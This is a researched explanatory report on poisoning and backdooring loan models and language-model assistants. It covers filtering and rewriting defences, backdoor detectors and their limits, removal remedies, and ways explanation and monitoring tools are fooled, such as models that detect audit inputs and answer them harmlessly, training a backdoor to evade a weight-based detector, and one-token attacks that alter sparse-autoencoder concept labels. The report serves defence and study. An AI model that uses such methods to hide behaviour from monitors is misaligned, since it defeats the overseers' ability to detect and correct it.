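### Filtering 250 documents out of 100 million

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Its filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

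| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | 247 or 248 | about 100,000 |
| Kept | 2 or 3 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. This hardly matters if the developer discards everything flagged, because that removes only a thousandth of its clean text. But if people have to read the flagged documents at one a minute, it would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person, and they would also have to recognise the poison.

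Discarding flagged data is riskier with loan records. A filter that flags unusual borrowers removes the kinds of cases the model has seen least, and the model may then treat such applicants worse.

The 99% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. Developers can measure it only on poison they already have, while an attacker can write something new and, if the filter is public, revise it until it passes. The most effective poison in the agent study by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose, with no conversation template for a filter to look for. If the filter catches only half of 250 such documents, 125 remain. In the 250-document study, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so 125 might or might not be enough. If the filter does catch 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through, which is a large gain for the defender.

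### Rewriting documents before training

Rewriting every document avoids having to decide which ones are bad. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their software finds the most similar harmless examples in a trusted collection. A language model then rewrites the original, given those examples and a safety instruction. The developer fine-tunes only on the new versions. The rewriting is meant to break the link between the trigger and the harmful answer, either by removing the trigger or by making the answer harmless.

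Halloran and Bhatt poisoned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five known attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They compared rewriting with defences that act later:

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction only | Before training | 40.2% |
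| CROW, which makes the model's layers respond more consistently | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | While the model answers | 49.0% |
| Compressing the weights | After training | 71.5% |

Rewriting alone produced most of the improvement, and the trusted examples added about ten points. The trusted examples mattered more against poison without a trigger, which aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests generally. In that case, 2% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests, compared with 49% to 72% with the instruction alone and 26% to 35% with trusted examples.

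The method adds fairly little computing time. In the one attack that Halloran and Bhatt timed, it lengthened the whole run from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes because it slows down every answer. Fine-tuning on a rewritten clean dataset left average scores on seven standard benchmarks about the same or slightly higher.

But an attacker can still use a backdoor that works in three attempts out of ten, and for the largest model it worked in 44.6% of attempts. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish how much more likely. They tested fine-tuning sets, and rewriting the hundreds of millions of documents used in initial training would cost far more. Rewriting may also fail to remove poison that states a false rule as fact, because a good rewrite preserves meaning and so might preserve the rule.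 Nobody seems to have tested this.

The vendor could rewrite the assistant's questions and answers, but not loan records, because changing an income figure would make it wrong.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If some poison gets through, the next chance to catch it is in the finished model. Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger and the vendor runs 10,000 random tests. The chance that at least one test contains the trigger is

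1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

For a 95% chance that at least one test contains the trigger, the vendor needs about 3 million tests. Even a test that contains the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the loan model already misjudges 5% of applicants, 10,000 tests produce about 500 errors, and the one caused by the backdoor looks like the rest.

A detector therefore has to search for the backdoor instead of waiting to run into it.

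### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, an older detector for image classifiers, takes each answer the model can give and searches for a small change to the input that produces that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the detector reports a backdoor. The lender wouldn't learn much from this comparison, because a loan model has only two answers.

Finding a language model's backdoor trigger by trying every phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of just three tokens. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the markers that open a conversation, collects fragments of the text the model generates, and scores each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away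 from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft's announcement describes the false-alarm rate only as low. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the figures from the underlying paper. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. When the backdoor produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

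Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner starts from text that a model writes freely, but only one of 512 such texts from this model had anything to do with the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. BAIT, a scanner that looks for outputs a model is unusually likely to produce, missed these backdoors, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

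A detector can also wrongly flag clean models. In a small test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a forensic tool correctly identified all three backdoored models but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". A vendor that had to investigate every model it flagged would save no work by using the tool.

### Examining internal activity

Other detectors monitor the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. One such detector, a linear probe, scores each prompt using a weighted sum of those numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that were compared on pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt and scored the triggered prompt higher in more than 99% of them. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such probes brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned.

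*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined individual features in 1- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning them off might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger, which a vendor with a suspect model usually doesn't.

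*SpecGuard* (2026) checks each answer as the model produces it. Many services already run a small draft model that proposes the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. A triggered backdoor makes the large model's output differ from the draft, so the share of accepted words falls. In the main experiments, the method missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. False alarms came mostly from short answers. The method could fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models' outputs would then match. This is likely if the vendor fine-tunes both models on the same poisoned questions and answers.

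### Comparing a model with its original

The vendor built its assistant by fine-tuning a public language model, so it can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and study the difference. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measures how strongly that difference acts on each token. This measurement is nearly useless by itself, because even unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank tokens similarly. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most.

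The chosen token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method does not require running the suspect model. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe. After the differences were rescaled, the method no longer flagged those two models and still detected every backdoor.

Khilar then attacked the method. The most effective attack added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. All eight models trained this way evaded detection, and their backdoors still worked every time. All the models had well under a billion parameters and had learned an artificial task. Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only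 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

### BadBone and the six defences

A customer who adapts a downloaded model may activate a backdoor that did nothing before. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The customer uses visual prompt learning, which leaves the downloaded model unchanged and instead trains a border of pixels that goes around every image and makes the model perform a new task. The backdoor needs both this border and a trigger, a small white square.

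The attacker can't know what border the customer will train, so he imitates the process by training one on similar images. He then trains the model to misclassify images that have both this border and the square, and repeats the two steps. He also includes clean images in the training to keep the model accurate. With a ResNet50 model on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time after adaptation. Before adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model.

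Yang and colleagues tried three detectors and three removal methods:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each answer | Passed all six backdoored models as clean |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons, then reconstructs a trigger | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of the two BiT-M models; 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNet models |
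| NAD | Trains further on clean images, guided by a second copy of the model | Attack success on ResNet50 stayed at 99%; accuracy fell from 91% to 82% |
| CLP | Prunes suspicious parts of the network | Stopped the attack on ResNet18; accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to erase the backdoor | Backdoor remained on ResNet18; accuracy fell from 78% to 14% |

Dormancy can't fully explain the clean scans, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes them to it and Yang and colleagues give much the same reason. Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on the adapted models, with the border already in place, where the white square alone could trigger the backdoor. Neural Cleanse and ABS therefore missed backdoors that were fully active. Scanning again after adaptation is still sensible, but these results give little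 reason to rely on it.

For the attack to work, the attacker has to supply the model and know roughly what the customer will use it for, and the customer has to follow the supplier's advice on matching old labels to new ones. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the customer's task was recognising objects, the trigger worked 79% of the time but accuracy was only 11.5%, which any customer would notice. Help Net Security reports no known case in a deployed system. The experiments don't cover fine-tuned language models, so they provide little evidence about the lender's assistant.

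### Backdoors that no test can find

The detectors above have specific weaknesses that better methods might overcome, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical method can detect certain backdoors.

Their first construction adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's output with the attacker's answer. Finding a triggered input without the key means forging a signature. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions), which most cryptography already assumes. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker.

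The second construction is for simple networks that start from random numbers, and its backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read the weights. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly but chooses the starting numbers so that they conceal a key. Telling them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Later work has extended the result. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have hidden backdoors in the weights of larger, pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues have ruled out detection for one class of deep networks, even with unlimited computing power.

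These proofs leave the customer several options. One is to get a proof of honest training, provided that it also covers the random numbers. Another is to vary the inputs slightly and average the results. The lender could score a $12,000 application at several amounts within a few dollars of $12,000, and the average would defeat a backdoor hidden in the last digits. This works only if the range of amounts is larger than the attacker's change. A trainer who expects averaging can design a backdoor that needs a change of $500, and averaging over that range would start to distort honest scores. Varying the amount also does nothing against a backdoor triggered by a rare job title.

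The proofs are also about an attacker who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the rule for which inputs are triggers from those labels. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, poisoning can't teach it to the model either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct, which is consistent with this argument.

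Kaneko's result depends on having labelled examples of triggered inputs. Before an attack, the defender has none and may not know that a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after an attack, when the lender has many fraudulent applications and wants to know what else would have triggered the same approval.

### Removing a backdoor

Suppose the vendor learns that the loan model or the assistant has a backdoor. It has four main remedies.

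| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | What the vendor must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Mixed, from near-complete removal to no effect | Low | Clean data, preferably covering the hidden behaviour |
| Targeted unlearning | Good in some tests with a known trigger; less certain otherwise | Low to moderate | The trigger, or examples of the bad behaviour |
| Retraining without the poison | Follows from how training works, if all the poison is gone | Low for the loan model; very high for a large language model | All training data with provenance, plus code and settings |
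| Rollback to an earlier version | Equally sound, if that version predates the attack | Very low at first; loses later improvements | Old model files, their hashes, matching software, and the date of the attack |

Further training on clean data is the easiest removal method to try, but it is also the least reliable. In the poisoning experiments, it removed some backdoors but not others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any neural network, at roughly the same size, so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes its weights. A vendor would probably notice that its fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

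Targeted unlearning trains a model to stop a specific bad behaviour. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with correct answers, as Souly and colleagues did when they nearly eliminated their language-switching backdoor. If the trigger is unknown, the developer can disturb the model's internal activity during training and teach it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this method improved removal in the models tested, but the method isn't guaranteed to work in general.

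Removing the part of the model that seems responsible is less dependable. When Khilar reset every weight the detector had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The detector had found a trace of the trigger, but the behaviour came from elsewhere in the network.

Blocking the trigger phrase isn't enough either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. After any repair, the vendor should therefore test variations on the trigger as well as the exact phrase.

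The natural remedy for the loan model is to retrain it, which the vendor does every month anyway, but the vendor first has to remove the false records. If it can't tell which of the compromised lender's records are false, it can drop all of that lender's records, which make up 5,000 of every 200,000, or 2.5% of the data. If the assistant's backdoor came from the vendor's own questions and answers, the vendor can fine-tune the original language model again. If the backdoor was already in that language model, the vendor needs a different model, because it has neither the data nor the money to retrain the original.

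Rolling back to an earlier model is the fastest fix, but the vendor has to know how far back to go. Suppose an attacker altered 20 loan records each month from January, and the vendor discovers this in November. The October model is no safer than the current one because it was also trained on altered records. The last version certain to be free of them is the previous December's, which was trained without almost a year of repayment data. After testing that version on recent loans, the vendor might use it for a week or two while retraining the current model on the cleaned records.

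## How explanation tools are made to mislead

If a backdoor makes a loan model approve anyone with a rare job title, an explanation tool should list the job title as the main reason for those approvals. Lenders also use explanations to check that a model doesn't base decisions on gender or race, and to tell applicants why their applications were refused. But the tool computes its explanations from the model's outputs, the application and a set of reference data, and an attacker may control any of these.

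### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular explanation tools. In their general form, they change parts of an application, send the altered copies to the model, and estimate from the scores how much each input contributed. They do this without using the model's weights.

LIME uses copies that are close to the original. Suppose the applicant who asked for $12,000 has $30,000 of debt, a two-year credit history and a score of 40 out of 100. The tool tries some variations:

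| Application | Debt | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | $30,000 | 2 years | 40 |
| Copy 1 | $31,000 | 2 years | 39 |
| Copy 2 | $29,000 | 2 years | 41 |
| Copy 3 | $30,000 | 3 years | 42 |
| Copy 4 | $31,000 | 3 years | 41 |

One simple formula gives all five scores: start at 40, subtract 1 point for each extra $1,000 of debt, and add 2 points for each extra year of history. The explanation consists of the points subtracted for debt and the points added for history.

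Real models are rarely this tidy, so LIME generates hundreds or thousands of copies and looks for the simple formula *g* that fits them best. If *f* is the loan model and *z* is an altered copy, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over all the copies, and the squared term is the formula's error on each one. The penalty Ω(*g*) grows with the number of inputs the formula uses, which keeps the explanation short. The weight *w*(*z*) makes nearby copies count more. A common choice is exp(−*d*²/*σ*²), where *d* is the copy's distance from the original application and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2*σ* has a weight of 0.02.

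SHAP compares the applicant with a set of other people, called the reference data. Suppose the reference is one applicant with $5,000 of debt, a ten-year history and a score of 80. To determine how much of the 40-point difference in scores to attribute to debt and how much to history, SHAP also runs the model on two mixtures of the applicants' data. High debt with a long history scores 60, and low debt with a short history scores 65.

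Shortening the reference applicant's credit history first lowers the score by 15 points (80 to 65). Shortening it after raising the debt lowers the score by 20 (60 to 40). SHAP averages the two and assigns −17.5 points to credit history. The same calculation gives −22.5 for debt, and the contributions add up to −40, the full change in the score. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could change, and with more reference applicants, it averages over those too. With 20 inputs, there are about a million ways to mix the applicant's values with a reference applicant's, so the software usually evaluates only a sample of them.

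LIME and SHAP can disagree even if nobody has tampered with anything, because LIME describes the effect of small changes to one applicant's data, while SHAP explains why her result differs from others'. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So the lender can't treat disagreement between the tools as a sign of an attack.

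### A model that answers the tool differently

Both tools run the model on made-up applications. SHAP, for example, might combine one applicant's age of 22 with another's 25-year credit history. If the model's builder can distinguish these applications from real ones, they can make the model respond differently to them.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of this kind. Each contained a biased classifier *f*, a harmless classifier *ψ* and a detector of artificial inputs:

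- if the detector takes the input for a real record, the model returns *f*'s answer;
- if it takes the input for an artificial one, the model returns *ψ*'s answer.

The detector was an ordinary classifier, trained on real records and on copies altered the way the explanation tool alters them. Real people therefore received biased decisions, while the harmless classifier handled most of the explanation tool's queries.

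The researchers used three public datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime describes US communities, and German Credit describes loan applicants. To make the test as clear as possible, the researchers based the biased classifier on a single sensitive feature, such as race or gender. They based the harmless classifier on one or two features unrelated to the sensitive one. For German Credit they used the size of the loan payments relative to income, and for the other datasets they added made-up features.

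| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,172 | 1,994 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive feature | Race | Share of white residents | Gender |
| LIME ranked the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first: one harmless feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| The same, with two harmless features | 67% | 71% | – |
| Real records on which the model built to fool LIME agreed with the biased classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
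| Real records on which the model built to fool SHAP agreed with it | 91% | 75% | 80% |

All the percentages are for the tenth of each dataset that the researchers held back for testing, so the German Credit figures are based on only 100 applicants.

LIME was easier to fool. In one COMPAS example, the attack changed its coefficient for race from −0.42 to zero and gave the made-up feature 0.42 instead. SHAP was harder to fool because its contributions must add up to the gap between the actual prediction and the average one. According to Slack and colleagues, this tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out. The attack on SHAP also had a drawback for the attacker. In Communities and Crime, the model's predictions differed from the biased classifier's on a quarter of real records, presumably because the detector misclassified many of them as artificial.

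The attack can work even with an imperfect detector. The F1 score measures the detector's performance by combining missed detections and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best. LIME's explanations failed once F1 exceeded about 0.8. SHAP's began to deteriorate at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias from SHAP completely.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the loan model scores women 20 points lower than otherwise identical men, and the tool estimates this gap by comparing altered copies that differ in gender. The detector spots 95% of the copies, regardless of gender, and the harmless classifier that answers them ignores gender. The remaining 5% show the full gap, so the tool measures

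0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1 point

This is 5% of the true effect. If debt and credit history each account for several points in the same explanation, gender drops towards the bottom of the list. A detector that spots only 80% of the copies still reduces the measured gap to 4 points. SHAP would not shrink the effect in exactly this proportion, because it also has to account for the applicant's real score.

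Changing the tool's settings gave little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the researchers altered how fast the weights fall with distance, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the number of reference points from 10 to 5 or 15. Switching to a different tool helped more. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A lender could therefore get some protection by running a tool that the vendor did not expect. The lender in the example uses the vendor's own tool, so the vendor knows which tool to prepare for.

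A bias as crude as the one in these experiments would show up even without an explanation tool. The biased classifier makes the real decisions, so if it refuses all women, the lender can calculate from those decisions that their approval rate is zero. A realistic attacker would hide a smaller gap and, if anyone noticed it, blame it on differences in income or debt. Approval rates alone can't show whether that is true, so an auditor might turn to an explanation tool.

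The lender could also take real applications, change only the gender and compare the scores. These copies look much more like real applications than LIME's random variations do, so they would probably be harder for a detector to spot, though Slack and colleagues did not test this. The check works only if gender is one of the model's inputs. A model can discriminate through a postcode or job title without receiving the applicant's gender.

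### Small changes to an input

An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to change its inputs. Some explanation methods use gradients, which measure how fast the model's score changes as each input changes. A gradient describes the model at a single point and can differ sharply a short distance away.

Suppose a model ignores debt up to $30,000 and subtracts 1 point for each $1,000 above that. An applicant with $29,999 of debt has a gradient of zero, so the explanation gives debt no weight. If she owed $30,001, each extra $1,000 would lower her score by a point, so debt would appear in the explanation even though her score had changed by only a thousandth of a point.

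Large neural networks can have many such bends, and an image has thousands of pixels that an attacker can adjust. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed images imperceptibly and obtained almost any explanation they wanted. Sarpong and Commey also treat it as well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary explanations with hardly any effect on the prediction. A loan applicant has much less room to do this, because an application has far fewer inputs and the lender can check many of them against bank statements.

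A dishonest vendor can prepare the model so that small changes have large effects. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with counterfactual explanations, which describe what an applicant would have to change to get a better decision. To find such a change, software often starts from the application and adjusts it step by step until the decision improves. A different starting point can lead to a different answer.

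Researchers trained models on the Communities and Crime dataset so that two groups appeared to need about the same amount of change to get a favourable decision. With one popular search method, the average distance to a favourable decision was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other. After a small, fixed change to the second group's records, its average fell to 1.8, a reduction by a factor of about 20. With three other methods, the distance fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. An auditor who examined only unaltered records would have seen nearly equal treatment with three of the four methods. With the fourth, DiCE, the groups differed by 7 points, or 14%, even without the change. A vendor supplying a lender could use the same trick to give favoured applicants advice that is much easier to follow.

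### Choosing the reference data

SHAP explains a decision by comparing the applicant with people in a reference dataset. An attacker who chooses that dataset can therefore change the explanation without changing the model, the application or SHAP's code.

Suppose a model gives every man 70 points. Women who work full time also get 70, but women who work part time get 50. A part-time woman wants to know why she scored 20 points below the men. The answer depends on the reference:

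| Reference | Reference score | Contribution of gender | Contribution of working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who works part time | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| A man who works full time | 70 | −10 | −10 |
| Half of each | 70 | −15 | −5 |

If half the men in the real data work part time, the correct figure for gender is −15. A vendor that selects only full-time men for the sample gets −10 instead and can say that working hours matter as much as gender. An auditor who compares the scores in the sample with those in the full data finds no difference, because every man scores 70.

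*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) turned this weakness into an attack on a fairness audit. In the paper's scenario, the auditor receives the model's scores for everyone in the company's data and finds that one group does worse. The company replies that legitimate differences between the groups explain the gap. To test this, the auditor uses SHAP to explain one group's scores, with the other group as the reference. The features' average contributions then add up to the difference between the groups' average scores, so SHAP appears to show how much of the gap comes directly from the sensitive feature.

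For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of its full records. SHAP needs a sample anyway because the full calculation takes a lot of computing, and some of its standard software automatically draws 100 records from any larger reference set. The company chooses its sample to make the sensitive feature look unimportant while keeping the scores close to those of the whole group. The auditor uses two statistical tests to compare the sample's scores with those of the full set, but both tests can fail to detect the selection.

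Across four real datasets, the attack reduced the sensitive feature's contribution by at most 90% without detection. In one example from Adult Income, a dataset about people's earnings, gender went from the feature with the most negative contribution to sixth place. An auditor who runs the genuine SHAP software on the supplied sample will get exactly the figures the company reported, so this check does not reveal the attack.

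The auditor in this scenario has the scores for the full data but not the inputs. Comparing the inputs too would expose the crude selection in the example above, where the share of part-time men falls from half to zero. A better remedy is for the auditor to draw a random sample. The lender can do this fairly easily because it holds its own applicants' records, but it needs software that accepts its reference data. For an outside auditor, the contract must also provide a right of access.

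Misleading users is even easier for someone who can edit the explanation tool itself. Laberge and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated how the contributions are calculated, and changing a few lines of code could leave gender off the printed list. As with signed weights, a valid signature on the tool offers no protection if the vendor made the change.

### Explanation methods designed to resist attack

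Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied LIME's value for each feature by SHAP's to combine the strengths of the two tools. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment on two-branch models and got nearly the same results. SHLIME identified race as the main feature in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and got worse only gradually after that.

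This doesn't show that SHLIME would withstand an attacker who expects it. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME or SHAP and acknowledge that a fair test needs one built for the combination, which they left for later work. Because SHLIME multiplies the two tools' values, an attacker who pushes LIME's value for race to zero makes the product zero, whatever SHAP's value is. Two negative contributions also give a positive product, so the lender couldn't tell whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

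Another approach is to look for two-branch models directly, by checking whether a model treats real and artificial records differently. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report that an earlier detector of this kind missed a model they had trained with the defence in mind.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) comes with a mathematical guarantee, but for a different attack and a particular type of model. This type of system runs an underlying model many times on each input, typically 1,000, showing it only a random selection of the features each time, and returns the most common answer. A feature's importance is proportional to how often the model gives that winning answer when the selection includes the feature. Suppose the winning answer is "complaint". If the model gives it for 90% of the selections with the word "refund" and 60% of those with the word "Tuesday", "refund"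 gets the higher score. The method reuses predictions the system has already made, so it adds only about 0.03 seconds.

An attacker who changes a few words to change the answer, and tries to keep those words out of the explanation, can influence only the selections that contain a changed word. To win the vote, he has to change the result for many of those selections, which raises the changed words' importance. Wang and Jia use this to calculate a minimum number of changed words that must appear among the most important ones. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, with 99% statistical confidence in their tests. It weakens as he changes more words and strengthens if the tool reports a longer list.

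Another test of EnsembleSHAP used an ordinary attack, in which trigger words misled the classifier on a set of film reviews. The five words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for a method based on the same theory as SHAP.

The guarantee doesn't cover a vendor that builds the model to deceive the tool, because it assumes an attacker who changes only the input. It would also be hard to use for lending. In the text experiments, each selection hid 80% of the words, and a film review often still makes sense with that much missing. Hiding the same share of a loan application, 12 of 15 fields, would leave the model with too little information to judge most applicants.

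### Proving that the calculation was correct

A vendor can prove that it ran the agreed explanation method honestly, instead of making the method more robust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) develops such a proof for LIME, so a bank can keep its model secret while customers check the explanations.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't feasibly find other weights that match it. For each application, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This type of proof shows, without revealing the secret numbers used in a calculation, that somebody did the calculation correctly.

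If the proof passes, the customer knows that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it followed the agreed version of LIME. The bank can't use one model for decisions and a more lenient one for explanations, or switch models for certain customers. It also can't choose which altered copies LIME tries, because two random numbers, one from the bank and one from the customer, together determine them. Otherwise, the bank could run LIME many times and report the most flattering result.

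On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof took up to 1.5 minutes. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that looks for the nearest point where the model's decision changes, and explains the model there, took almost 5 minutes per proof. The models tested were very small, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six decision trees. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof lowered their accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

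At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for the lender's 10,000 daily decisions would take 250 hours of computing, which would keep about ten such servers running day and night. Proving only the refusals, or a random sample chosen by an auditor, would take less computing. A larger loan model would take more, and the assistant's language model is far larger than any model in the experiments.

The proof shows that the bank applied LIME correctly to a particular model, but that model can still be deceptive. Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank can train a model to give innocent explanations alongside biased decisions. A two-branch model could pass this check too. The bank would commit to the whole model, including the detector and the harmless classifier, and LIME's explanation would accurately describe how the model handles LIME's artificial inputs. The system requires the bank to disclose the model's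 general structure, so a customer might notice a separate detector, but not necessarily one that training has blended into the weights. Preventing this deception requires a proof of honest training, the resource-intensive remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss for undetectable backdoors. Yadav and colleagues leave such proofs to other work.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no tool that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. They describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, so the outcomes look fair, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. To tell whether group membership caused this difference, an auditor has to know how the model would have treated the same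 person in the other group. Records of past decisions don't contain that information, so the auditor has to make assumptions about cause and effect.

Explanations are still useful even when a lender doesn't trust the vendor. If the tool lists gender as a main reason for refusals, the lender should investigate, since the vendor has no obvious motive to fake that result. But the lender learns rather little if gender doesn't appear.

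### Explanations of language models

LIME and SHAP suit a loan model with a few dozen inputs. For a language model such as the lender's assistant, researchers often look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list. Most entries in the list are zero, and each of the others ideally stands for one concept. People or other models then give the entries labels such as "complaints about fees". A monitoring tool can display the labels of the entries with the highest values to show what the model is processing.

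Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily someone could change those labels. They used three open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and a search program that could replace or add only one token in a short text. In one type of test, they aimed to make the concept list as different as possible from the original. In another, they aimed to make it resemble the list for an unrelated text, for example by making a harmful request look harmless.

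One token was usually enough to do considerable damage. In the main experiment, only about 20% to 30% of the original top concepts remained after the first type of attack. The second type nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The researchers could also target single concepts. They switched off about 90% of those they chose, and switched on more than 60% of those they chose from the concepts the unrelated text had activated. They consistently failed to switch on the concepts with the lowest values, probably because many of these never respond to any text.

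The language model's own activations changed much less. The researchers trained simple classifiers on them to recognise broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and usually less than 2. The attacks had therefore greatly changed the sparse autoencoder's output but left most of the broad meaning in the model. However, the search program was trying to fool the autoencoder, and an attacker who targeted the simple classifiers might do equally well against them, so this result doesn't make them a safe replacement.

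Harmless edits also changed the lists. Replacing one word with a synonym removed roughly 30% of the top concepts on average, though it never switched the individually selected concepts on or off. If the lender's monitoring tool reports different concepts for two versions of a customer's letter, the cause may be an attack or a change of wording.

The search for an effective token needed access to the language model's weights and the autoencoder. Anyone can get these for an open model, but the same attack would be harder for an outsider if the model were secret. Li and colleagues found that altered texts also worked on other models, though noticeably less well. They tested texts of up to about 30 tokens. One token is a fairly large part of a text that short, so the effect on a ten-page loan file could be smaller.

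The assistant can also describe its reasoning in words, but that account is not tamper-proof evidence of how it reached an answer.

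## How testing tools are compromised

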